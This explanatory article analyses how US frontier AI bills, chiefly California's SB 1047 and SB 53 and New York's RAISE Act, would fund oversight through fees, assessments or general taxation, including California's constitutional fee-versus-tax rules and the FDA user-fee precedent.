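# Fee and funding provisions in California's SB 1047 and other US frontier AI bills

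## How a law can make AI developers pay for their own oversight

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Congress have written bills to regulate frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. The bills usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They typically require developers to write safety plans, publish or file them, and report serious incidents to a public office. That office needs staff who can evaluate the filings, and several of the bills would charge developers to pay for them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a fee for this purpose until late in its passage through the legislature, and New York's RAISE Act contains an assessment on large developers.

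### Where the money can come from

The simplest source of funding is general taxation. A tax is a compulsory charge that raises revenue and need not match the cost of any service or regulation. Taxes provide most of the money in California's General Fund, which pays for education, health care, prisons and most other public services, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 41* (2026). An AI office funded this way would compete with those services for money every year.

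A regulatory fee is a charge on regulated firms, limited to the reasonable cost of regulating them. Restaurants, to take an example from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Proposition 26* (2010), pay fees that cover the health inspectors. An assessment is a recurring charge that divides a regulator's costs, or a set sum, among the firms it oversees, and each firm's part is its pro rata share. The two overlap a good deal. An ordinary fee starts from a price per license or filing, while an assessment starts from the office's budget and works down to each firm. (California's tax documents also use "assessment" for certain charges on property owners, which is a different thing.)

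A law can also direct penalties to the regulator. Fines come in only after someone breaks the law, and nobody can forecast the amounts, so they are a poor way to pay staff. An office that depended on them would also have a financial incentive to find violations.

A law that charges developers has to specify who pays, how the fee is calculated, which account receives the money, and who may authorize spending it. If an oversight office costs $10 million a year and five developers qualify, equal shares would be $2 million each. Dividing the cost by revenue would put most of it on the largest company, while dividing it by number of filings would put most of it on the company that releases models most often.

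The statute can set the dollar amount or leave it to an agency. California routinely lets agencies decide. In *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber* (2024), Justice Liu cited laws under which the Medical Board determines fees for a physicians' wellness program and the Department of Food and Agriculture sets inspection fees for milk producers. The case concerned an initiative that would have required the Legislature itself to enact the amount of every new or higher state charge. The California Supreme Court kept the initiative off the 2024 ballot, holding that so large a change to the state's plan of government could not be made by initiative. An AI bill can therefore still let an agency set the fee once the agency knows its costs.

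The choice of account determines what else the money could fund. A special fund is a state account that the state can use only for purposes named in law. For example, revenue from California's 1988 tobacco tax goes into a dedicated fund, which the Legislature may spend on four listed purposes, including health education and research on tobacco-related disease.

A regulator that collects fees usually cannot spend them until the legislature passes an appropriation, which authorizes the spending of public money. Some laws avoid this wait with a continuous appropriation, which remains in effect until it is repealed. Proposition 42, a tax measure on California's November 2026 ballot, contains one to cover the cost of defending the measure in court. According to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, that money is available "without regard to fiscal years."

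### A working example: drug user fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies to review their products since Congress authorized the fees in 1992. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* describes the two main charges, a fee on certain applications to sell a drug and a yearly program fee on certain approved products.

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, a company pays the FDA $4,600,753 for an application that requires clinical data, half that for one that does not, and a program fee of $416,857. These figures come from *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA estimates base revenue of about $1.515 billion for the year, before inflation and other adjustments.

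The agency sets the rates by using past trends to weigh the resources it needs against the number of applications it expects. Total revenue and individual rates can therefore move in opposite directions. From fiscal 2026 to 2027, base revenue rose by almost 6%, but the application fee fell by 1.7% and the program fee by 5.7%.

The FDA's authority to charge prescription drug user fees also expires, and the agency would lose the fees if Congress did not renew that authority. Congress last renewed it in September 2022, through September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page.

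FDA fees are only partly comparable to fees on AI developers. A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, so the fee buys a prompt decision, which the company badly wants. A developer that files a safety plan under a disclosure law is not waiting for permission, so it gets little in return for a fee, and the fee needs another justification.

### Fee or tax: the California problem

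In California, that justification can affect whether a charge counts as a regulatory fee or a tax, regardless of its name in the bill. A fee needs a simple majority in each house of the Legislature, or 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. A tax needs two-thirds, or 54 and 27. A sponsor may therefore have enough votes for a fee but not for the same charge if it counts as a tax.

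The two-thirds rule dates from Proposition 13 in 1978, which left unclear whether the rule covered charges that paid for programs of wide public benefit. The leading dispute was over a charge that the state began to collect in 1991 from companies that made, or had once made, products containing lead. The state spent the money on lead poisoning programs. Sinclair Paint argued that the charge was a tax because the programs benefited the public at large and required nothing of the company except payment. In 1997 the California Supreme Court held that the charge was a regulatory fee, which a simple majority could enact.

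Voters narrowed that opening in November 2010 with Proposition 26, which rewrote Article XIII A, section 3 of the *California Constitution* to reverse the presumption. A tax is now "any levy, charge, or exaction of any kind imposed by the State" unless it fits one of five exceptions. Two exceptions cover benefits and services provided directly and only to those who pay. Others cover the use of state property and fines or penalties for breaking the law. A penalty clause in an AI bill therefore does not trigger the two-thirds vote requirement.

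An AI oversight fee would need the remaining exception, which covers the state's reasonable regulatory costs in issuing licenses and permits, in "performing investigations, inspections, and audits", in enforcing agricultural marketing orders, and in administrative enforcement and adjudication. This wording appears to cover auditing a developer's compliance with its safety plan. It is less certain to cover reading filings that nobody has to approve, though that could fairly be called part of an inspection. Public education, grants for safety research or a public computing cluster would be much harder to justify under the exception.

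California has used a single fee to fund both oversight and broader public programs before. Its oil recycling fee has paid for inspections of recycling facilities, as well as public information, local collection programs and research projects. In 2010, the Legislative Analyst's Office cited it as an example of a regulatory fee with broad public benefit. The office warned that new laws to create or extend charges that Proposition 26 reclassified as taxes would need a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

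Section 3 also puts the burden of proof on the state. If a developer sues, the state must show it is more likely than not that the charge is not a tax, that it raises no more than the reasonable cost of the regulatory work, and that each payer's share is fairly or reasonably related to the burden the payer puts on that work or the benefit it gets from it. In the example of the $10 million office, a fee schedule that raised $15 million would fail the second test. Equal shares could fail the third if one developer filed twenty reports a year and another filed one. Shares based on revenue could be challenged on the same ground, since a company with more revenue does not necessarily make more work for the regulator. Timesheets and a record of filings would be useful evidence, and a drafter can require the agency to keep them.

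California's Seismic Safety Commission is a troubling precedent for charging AI developers to fund a small expert office. The state created the commission in 1975 and later funded it, at about $1.3 million a year, with a fee on insurance companies. When the fee was about to expire in 2012, Governor Jerry Brown proposed to extend it. The Legislative Analyst's Office concluded that under Proposition 26 the extension would be a tax and would need a two-thirds vote of the Legislature, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 26 (2010)*. The commission advises on earthquake risk and does not regulate insurers. A fee on AI developers would be easier to defend if it funded an office that audited them and brought enforcement cases than if it funded one that mostly studied and advised, as the commission does.

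A tax can avoid the Legislature's two-thirds vote if it goes to the voters as an initiative. In *Kennedy Wholesale, Inc. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1991), Justice Panelli rejected a tobacco distributor's claim that the 1988 tobacco tax, itself an initiative, was invalid without a two-thirds vote. The rule in section 3 refers to the two houses of the Legislature and does not mention initiatives, while another part of the constitution provides that an initiative takes effect if a majority approves it. Panelli also noted that the next section of Proposition 13 required a two-thirds vote of local electorates for some local taxes, which showed that voters knew how to impose that requirement on themselves.

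That decision predates Proposition 26, which reworded section 3. But the new wording still requires "an act passed by" two-thirds of the members of each house, and the court based its reasoning on that feature. The California Court of Appeal has since relied on *Kennedy Wholesale* to uphold a local special tax that voters proposed and passed with less than two-thirds of the vote. In 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office still said that either the Legislature or the voters can raise state taxes. The two-thirds rule almost certainly does not bind a statewide initiative that charges AI developers, even if the charge is a tax.

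In November 2026, voters restricted taxes in another way by approving Proposition 42, as CBS News (2026) projected. The measure bars new state taxes on the ownership or control of personal property, including business interests and intellectual property. It also bars most retroactive taxes, and it applies to initiatives as well as to the Legislature. Because it uses section 3's definition of "tax", it does not cover genuine regulatory fees. But if a charge for owning a frontier model failed the regulatory-cost test, it might be banned outright, and no majority in the Legislature could override the ban. It is unclear how the courts will interpret the measure. At the same election, voters rejected Proposition 43, which would have required a two-thirds vote for local special taxes, as Yu (2026) reported in *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*. The rejection did not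 change the rules for state charges.

### Should the industry pay?

The usual moral argument for charging developers is the polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. California's environmental programs relied on such fees, and Legal Planet's *My vote for the most important ballot initiative for California's environment* (2010) warned that Proposition 26 would be particularly hard on those programs. Sinclair Paint made the standard counterargument, that taxpayers should fund a program that protects everyone. The company lost in court, but voters partly adopted its position in 2010. The California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* for the measure listed fees for harms "caused by the fee-payer's business" among those that would need a two-thirds vote.

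The principle supports charging AI developers, but it doesn't settle how to divide the charge among them. A regulator can count the cans of lead paint a company sold, but nobody can yet measure one developer's share of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even if that share could be measured, the relevant quantity under section 3 is the payer's burden on the regulator.

A more practical argument is that a fee gives the regulator a steady budget. Brown tried to keep the insurers' fee for this reason. But a fee can lapse, as that episode shows, and the drug fees need renewal too. A fee on frontier developers would also have only a handful of payers. If one of five equal payers merges with another or drops below the threshold, either the remaining four each pay a quarter more or the office loses a fifth of its income.

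Congress adopted fees on drug companies largely so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and get through its backlog. An AI office would have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies it oversees, so fee money would help only if the office may spend it on competitive salaries. A state pay scale still applies when the money comes from industry, so the bill may need a hiring provision alongside the fee.

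The most serious objection is that fees make a regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. Marcia Angell, a physician and former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has argued that user fees put the FDA on the industry's payroll. Her point has some force, since the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal and commits to review deadlines as part of the deal. Defenders can answer that the fees are compulsory and that no company may withhold them over an unwelcome decision. This answer is strongest where the statute fixes the formula and does not expire. It is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect, because a few developers would each supply a large part of the budget, so each one's lobbying would matter more whenever the legislature reopened the terms.

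Critics also say that customers end up paying. Thomas Hiltachk, the proponent of the initiative that the court blocked in 2024, complained in its text about "hidden 'fees' passed through to consumers" in the price of goods. Some of the cost of an AI fee would no doubt reach customers this way, but the sums are small. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, classifies a frontier developer as large only if its annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million, and a $2 million share is less than 0.4% of that revenue. If the state used general taxes instead, people who don't use the product would pay as well.

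Smaller firms have a stronger objection, at least to a flat fee. An application fee of $4.6 million is minor for a large drug company but could bankrupt a start-up, so Congress let small companies seek a waiver for their first application. A revenue threshold is a simpler way to protect small AI developers, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world, take up months of the regulator's time, and owe nothing.

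## SB 1047: the fee clause and its removal in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to developers of covered models, which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations or models of similar ability. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also had to file certifications with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would charge them a fee for its work. Amendments in August removed the fee and the Division, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September.

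### How the fee worked

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on April 16, placed the fee in a proposed section 11547.6 of the Government Code. The section would have required the Division to levy fees that were "in an amount sufficient to cover the reasonable costs of administering this section" but did not exceed those costs.

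The first half of the clause set a minimum for fee revenue, so that the Division could not undercharge developers and leave taxpayers to make up the difference, and the second half set a maximum. Both refer to the same costs, so on a strict reading the revenue had to equal them. The Division could only have estimated the right fee, because it would have had to set it before knowing how many developers would file. Suppose it expected to spend $10 million and receive 20 certifications, so it charged $500,000 for each. It would be $2.5 million short if it received 15, and would collect $2.5 million too much if it received 25. The clause had no rule for either case, such as a reserve, a refund or a credit toward the next year's fee.

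The Division would also have had to charge a fee, because the clause is in a list of things the Division "shall" do. The digest at the front of the bill, a summary by the Legislature's lawyers, uses the word "authorize" instead.

The clause left the dollar amount to the Division and didn't specify who would pay. It named only one charge, for submitting a certification, but the word "including" allowed others. The Division could probably have charged the outside firms it was to accredit to check developers' compliance. Charging operators of large computing clusters would have been harder to justify, because their duty to screen customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model was in a different part of the bill.

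The certification fee would have reached even developers that claimed an exemption. In the April text, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably rule out that its model had hazardous capabilities, but it still had to file a certification explaining why. Developers without an exemption had to certify their compliance every year, so a charge per certification would have cost the developer of a riskier model more over time. This fits the principle that each payer's share should reflect the work it causes. Charging the same for every certification would have fitted that principle less well, since the Division might take a day to read one and a month to read another. The clause did not require any particular method of dividing the cost.

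Much of the Division's work was unrelated to certifications. It had to issue guidance on AI emergencies, draft model jury instructions, and appoint a committee on open-source AI whose tasks included advising on tax credits. All of this counted as "administering this section", so the developers who filed certifications would have paid for it. Some of these tasks are hard to describe as inspection or audit, so a developer could have argued in court that the charge was partly a tax under Proposition 26.

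The digest lists the bill as needing only a majority vote, so the Legislature's lawyers evidently considered the charge a regulatory fee, though a court could have disagreed. The final votes suggest that the classification also mattered politically. According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9. The Senate vote would have been enough for a tax, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required. The bill no longer contained a fee by then, and it probably would not have won more support with one.

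### Where the money would go

All the fees were to go into a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund. The bill created this fund inside the General Fund but limited its use to carrying out section 11547.6, so it would have worked like a special fund.

The Division would have needed an appropriation to spend the fees, so the Legislature would have controlled its budget even though developers supplied the money. If developers had paid $10 million and the Legislature had released $7 million, the other $3 million would have stayed in the fund, and the Division would have had trouble defending $10 million as its reasonable cost. Companies that wanted a weaker Division could also have lobbied for a smaller appropriation each year without changing the fee clause.

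Funding for the start-up period was a bigger gap. The April text gave the Division until July 1, 2026 to issue guidance on which models the bill covered, and the Division would have needed staff to write it. But the bill contained no appropriation, and certification fees would arrive only when developers filed. The Division might have had no developers to charge when it opened, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzing a later version, described the covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The state could have advanced the Division money from the General Fund, but the clause did not specify whether later fees could repay it.

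The fee would have covered only the costs of section 11547.6. That section included the Division's advice to the Attorney General about possible violations, so fees could have paid for that advice. The Attorney General's own lawsuits fell outside the section and would have depended on that office's budget.

The fee also would not fund CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for safety research and "equitable innovation". The Department of Technology could pay for the cluster from the state budget, private donations, grants and local funds, and the CalCompute section would not take effect until a budget act provided money. Keeping CalCompute out of the fee made the fee easier to defend, since a cluster is hard to count as a regulatory cost.

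### Changes from February to September

The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times. The wording of the fee clause stayed the same until August, but other amendments changed the costs the fee had to cover and the number of developers who would pay.

| Version (2024) | Fee and fund | Oversight body | Other changes relevant to the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 (introduced) | Included | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | |
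| March 20, April 8, April 16 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Division must also issue guidance on which models qualify |
| April 30, May 16 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Division loses three duties |
| June 5 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Bill covers only models that cost over $100 million to train |
| June 20 | Unchanged | Division moves to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | |
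| July 3 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Division no longer accredits auditors |
| August 19 | Removed | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board; no Division | Developers no longer file certifications with a Division |
| August 22 | None | Unchanged | |
| September 3 (enrolled) | None | Unchanged | |

*SB 1047*, as introduced on February 7, already had the full fee clause and the fund. By June 5, the Division had lost three of the duties it had in April: hosting confidential forums where developers could share safety practices, giving the Legislature technical advice, and monitoring the market for AI models. Because the fee depended on the Division's costs, removing each duty would have reduced what developers owed without any edit to the fee clause.

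Concern about state spending may explain these cuts. On May 6 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 to place the bill on its suspense file, as LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records. The committee uses that file to hold bills above a certain cost until it can consider them together. It scheduled a hearing for May 16, and the Legislature amended the bill that day. But the cuts could date from the April 30 amendments, before the committee's vote. The bill never gave a figure for the Division's costs.

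The June 5 version of the bill probably reduced the number of developers who would pay the fee. It covered a model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, and it dropped the alternative test based on similar performance. With fewer developers paying, each would owe a larger share, but a $500,000 certification fee would still be less than 0.5% of the computing cost for any covered model.

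The California Legislature's July 3 text places the Division in the Government Operations Agency, which also contains the Department of Technology. That text marks its deletions and shows none for the Division's previous location, so the move dates from June 20. The new Board of Frontier Models supervised the Division. The bill created the Board in section 11547.6, so the fees also had to cover the Board's costs.

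The July 3 amendments also ended the Division's role in accrediting auditors, which had been its most likely source of fees other than certifications. By then the bill had also dropped the exemption, and every developer had to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model, then every year while the model remained in use. This made the Division's income more predictable and meant that nearly all of it would come from the companies it supervised most closely.

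### Why the Division and the fee went

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3, subject to amendments. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the removal of the Division to "stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead". The amendments gave three of the Division's responsibilities to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors.

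The August 19 amendments, which put the committee's changes into the bill, must have removed both the fee and its fund. Both were in the July 3 text, but the California Legislature's August 22 text contains neither and does not mark them as deleted.

The stated reason was the size of the institution, not the principle that developers should pay for it. But under this clause any additional overhead would have raised the fee, so an objection to the size was hard to separate from an objection to paying. A company that objected to a large Division may have been concerned about its own costs as well as the state's.

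When the drafters removed the Division, they could have kept the fee and had the Government Operations Agency, which the Division was part of, collect it. But they would have needed a new event to charge for, because developers no longer filed certifications with a Division. The agency's remaining work was also mostly rulemaking, which is harder to fit within the exception for regulatory costs than reviewing a company's filings.

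Business opponents made a broader argument about cost. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) warned that the bill could lead companies to relocate. CalChamber's *Economic Analysis* (2024) counted 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages in 2023 in one "AI-related" industry in California, and estimated that the industry generated about $1.86 billion in state income taxes. CalChamber argued that other states already had technology centers and would be cheaper to move to than foreign countries.

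These numbers overstate the stakes for AI. The industry code that CalChamber used covers research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences, and most of those employers would never have trained a covered model. The bill also applied to developers based outside California, so moving an office to Texas would not by itself have ended the obligation to file. A fee of a few hundred thousand dollars would rarely decide where a company puts its laboratory.

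CalChamber's argument is stronger against the bill as a whole. If compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits had driven away even 1% of that tax revenue, the state would have lost about $19 million a year, nearly twice the budget of a $10 million oversight office. Fees would have covered the Division's costs, but the state would have lost money overall. However, CalChamber would need to show that companies would leave, and the size of the industry is not evidence of that.

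### What the final bill had instead

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the version sent to the governor, required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations and guidance by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve them before they took effect. The bill reserved some of the Board's nine seats for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

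Neither the agency nor the Board had a dedicated source of revenue. The bill appropriated no money for them, so they would have had to compete for funding in the annual state budget. The regulator would not have come to depend on the industry's payments, but it would have been open to ordinary budget cuts. A governor or legislature that disliked the rules could also have cut funding for the office that had to update them.

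Developers would still have paid for a good deal of oversight, but the money would have gone to private firms. The bill would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026, to check its compliance. The July text had set the start date at January 1, 2028. The auditor would have had to produce a detailed report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full report on request.

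Under the final bill, each developer would in effect pay for its own audit through a private contract instead of a public fee. This had practical advantages. A developer with a complicated model would pay more because its audit would take longer, and the state would not need a formula to set the amount. Audits could begin without a state appropriation, and nobody could challenge the auditor's price as an unlawful tax.

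The disadvantage is that the developer would choose the auditor and could replace it the next year, which gives an auditor that wants to keep its client a reason to be lenient. A state office funded by compulsory fees has less reason to be lenient, because a company can't take its business elsewhere. The bill tried to limit this problem with binding rules on auditors' independence and penalties for auditors who broke them intentionally or recklessly. The Government Operations Agency would have issued those rules, so the quality of the private audits depended partly on an office with no assured budget. The agency's deadline for the rules was also a year after the first audits were due to begin.

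The enrolled bill directed civil penalties to the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, an existing state account, and gave the agency and the Board no claim on the money. The July 3 text had not named an account for the penalties. The penalty for a developer's first serious violation could reach 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later ones could reach 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. One such penalty could exceed several years of spending by a small office. But the penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or theft or created an imminent threat to public safety, so the state might have collected nothing for years.

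The enrolled bill also changed the plan for CalCompute, creating a 14-member consortium to design the cluster instead of having the Department of Technology commission it directly. The consortium had to report the estimated cost of building and maintaining CalCompute and recommend sources of funding. This planning work itself depended on a budget appropriation. If the University of California hosted the cluster, the university could accept private donations for it.

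Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, about six weeks after the fee was removed, so the veto did not decide whether developers should pay for a public regulator. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to prepare a new framework for regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

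## Two enacted laws: California's SB 53 without a fee and New York's RAISE Act with one

Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 does not charge developers for oversight, but New York's RAISE Act does, through an assessment that the state added in March 2026 and that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The laws are otherwise similar. Both place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers and count affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million revenue threshold.

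### SB 53 and the General Fund

The enacted bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), contains no fee, assessment or dedicated fund. It assigns duties to four agencies. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. The Attorney General, who runs the Department of Justice, sues developers that break the law and reports on whistleblower complaints. The Government Operations Agency's only task is to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 also proposed.

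None of these agencies licenses developers or routinely audits them. A fee for their work would have been hard to fit within California's exception for regulatory costs, though the part that paid for investigations might have qualified.

In August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year, all from the General Fund. The department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. It told the committee it could not do the work without new money.

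That estimate was for the July version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Amendments on September 5 sent them to OES instead. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore estimated costs to OES in the low millions of dollars a year. It also estimated costs of at least the low hundreds of thousands for the Department of Justice if the department hired enforcement staff, and possibly hundreds of thousands a year for the Department of Technology. The Senate's floor analysis that month still used the August figure for the Department of Justice, although much of the work had moved to OES.

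The Governor's budget for 2026–27 was closer to the August estimate. It requested eight positions and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million in later years, and two positions and $618,000 a year for OES. These figures come from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), in which staff recommended in March that both requests be left open. The Department of Justice thus requested as many staff as it had sought before it lost responsibility for the incident reports. It may need them for lawsuits, which require lawyers whether or not the department also reads the reports. Still, the episode shows how rough a cost estimate can be, and a fee based on the estimate would have been just as rough.

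The two requests total about $2.8 million for the first year. If five developers had split that equally, each would have paid about $560,000, or just over 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a large frontier developer. So the lack of a fee saved developers very little. It matters more to the agencies, because their funding depends on the annual budget.

The same budget proposal included $1.2 million and four positions to enforce a different law, the California AI Transparency Act, but that money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, a special fund that supports consumer protection cases. The state borrowed $130 million from that fund for the General Fund in 2024–25 and $150 million in 2025–26, with no mandatory repayment date, and budget staff expected the fund's balance to fall to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state could borrow from a fund for developers' fees in the same way unless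 the law prohibited it.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, they cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and the law does not name an account to receive the money, so they are not a substitute for a fee. SB 1047's final version did name an account. The July version of SB 53 had allowed penalties of up to $10 million and would have made developers hire independent auditors from 2030. The September amendments cut the maximum penalty and removed the audits, so the final law does not require developers to fund a regulator or pay an auditor.

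### CalCompute without state money

The CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for it. The Government Operations Agency had estimated that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors. But the state left CalCompute out of its budget in the May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on May 28, lists five items for the agency, none of which is CalCompute.

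A group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to publish its report by January 1, 2027, the deadline in SB 53. The group appears to be working outside the statute, under which state officials would have appointed the consortium's 14 members and paid their expenses.

On November 16 the Government Operations Agency proposed a new way to pay for CalCompute, StateScoop reported. Developers would pay a surcharge on their fees to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. Newsom had signed laws in September creating a framework for these organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

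A surcharge would be simple to collect, but it would raise money only when developers bought verification. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, developers would have to spend $25 million on verification to raise the $2.5 million that the agency wanted for planning alone, and a working cluster would cost far more. A surcharge would also make verification more expensive, even though the state wants developers to use it.

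The surcharge might also count as a tax, as a fee for CalCompute might have under SB 1047. The agency wants independent researchers to use the cluster to test advanced models and evaluate safety measures, so the cluster is more closely tied to oversight than a general research facility would be. But the consortium also wants to help universities, nonprofits and community groups that cannot afford commercial AI services.

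### How New York added its assessment

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes, which they then had to pass in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in her memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amending bill, S8828, on March 27, 2026.

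That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the article that the Legislature had passed in June and replaced it with a new one, which added both the oversight office and the assessment. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has worked on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The amendment also delayed the law's effective date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027.

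Most of the new article follows SB 53, often word for word, but SB 53 has no counterpart to the assessment. New York probably added it because it gave its office more to do; Hochul's request for greater specificity does not explain it. The office can write rules to implement the whole act, including new reporting requirements, while California gave no agency authority that broad. It will also receive incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, which may require staff who can respond quickly.

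### Section 1428 step by step

Section 1428 of the new article contains the assessment. It begins by prohibiting large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without filing a current disclosure statement and "paying the required share". A developer with no office in the state would still be covered if its model operated there.

The disclosure statement mostly covers identity and ownership. The developer must list the names it does business under, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so at any time in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of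 date. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

A developer that files a complete statement and pays its share has met the conditions in section 1428, however risky its model is. The office does not decide whether a developer may operate, as a licensing body would. Still, the payment is tied more closely to market access than SB 1047's certification fee was, because operating without paying is itself a violation.

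The Department of Financial Services then assesses large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Direct costs would include the salaries of the office's staff, and indirect costs would normally include part of the Department's rent, computer systems and management. The accounting rule for these shared costs could considerably change the amount developers owe. If the office spent $8 million directly and the Department added 25% for overhead, developers would owe $10 million in total.

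Large frontier developers would also pay for handling reports that others submit. Only they pay the assessment, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may report them too. The assessment probably doesn't fund the Attorney General's lawsuits, since the section covers the cost of administering the act and the Attorney General has a separate office.

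The penalties for breaking section 1428 are modest. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a statement or to correct false information in one, or $365,000 for a full year. The office can also levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed" on a developer that does not pay them on time.

It is unclear whether this amount is the debt itself or a penalty on top of it. DWT describes it as recovery of unpaid assessments. On that reading, a developer that owed $2 million would pay $2 million and could delay payment at little cost, because the section does not mention interest. If the amount is an additional penalty, the developer would pay $4 million in total. The section lists it among "civil penalties, fees, and costs", which could support either reading.

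Failing to file could cost much more under a different section, which lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large frontier developer does not transmit a document that the act requires. The disclosure statement seems to be such a document. That section does not list nonpayment as a violation, so a developer that filed on time but refused to pay might face only the office's charge. The act does not mention a court order to stop a developer from operating, though the Attorney General might be able to seek one under other laws.

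The penalty provision also has a drafting mistake. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read it as a frontier model operated by a large frontier developer, but a company fighting a penalty could dispute that reading.

### What "pro rata" leaves undecided

Section 1428 does not specify how to calculate each developer's pro rata share. The Department could divide the cost equally, by revenue, by number of models, or by the time its staff spend on each developer. The section also does not specify how often the Department will bill developers, whether it will bill in advance, or what happens if it collects too much. The office can probably settle these questions by making rules.

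The Department already has a model in section 206 of New York's Financial Services Law, under which it recovers its costs from the companies it supervises. Insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they receive in New York. For banks, the superintendent who leads the Department decides what division is fair. An AI developer's closest equivalent to premiums is revenue, so a formula based on revenue would be familiar to the Department's staff. The approach to banks is a precedent for a more flexible formula that accounts for how much supervision each company needs.

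Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five large frontier developers have a combined revenue of $200 billion.

| Hypothetical developer | Annual revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue | Equal share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $2 million | $5 million | 0.002% |
| B | $60 billion | $2 million | $3 million | 0.003% |
| C | $30 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million | 0.007% |
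| D | $9 billion | $2 million | $450,000 | 0.02% |
| E | $1 billion | $2 million | $50,000 | 0.2% |

Under the revenue formula, each developer would pay 0.005% of its revenue. E would pay 40 times as much under equal shares as under the revenue formula. The Department could also divide half the cost equally and half by revenue, in which case A would pay $3.5 million and E would pay $1.025 million.

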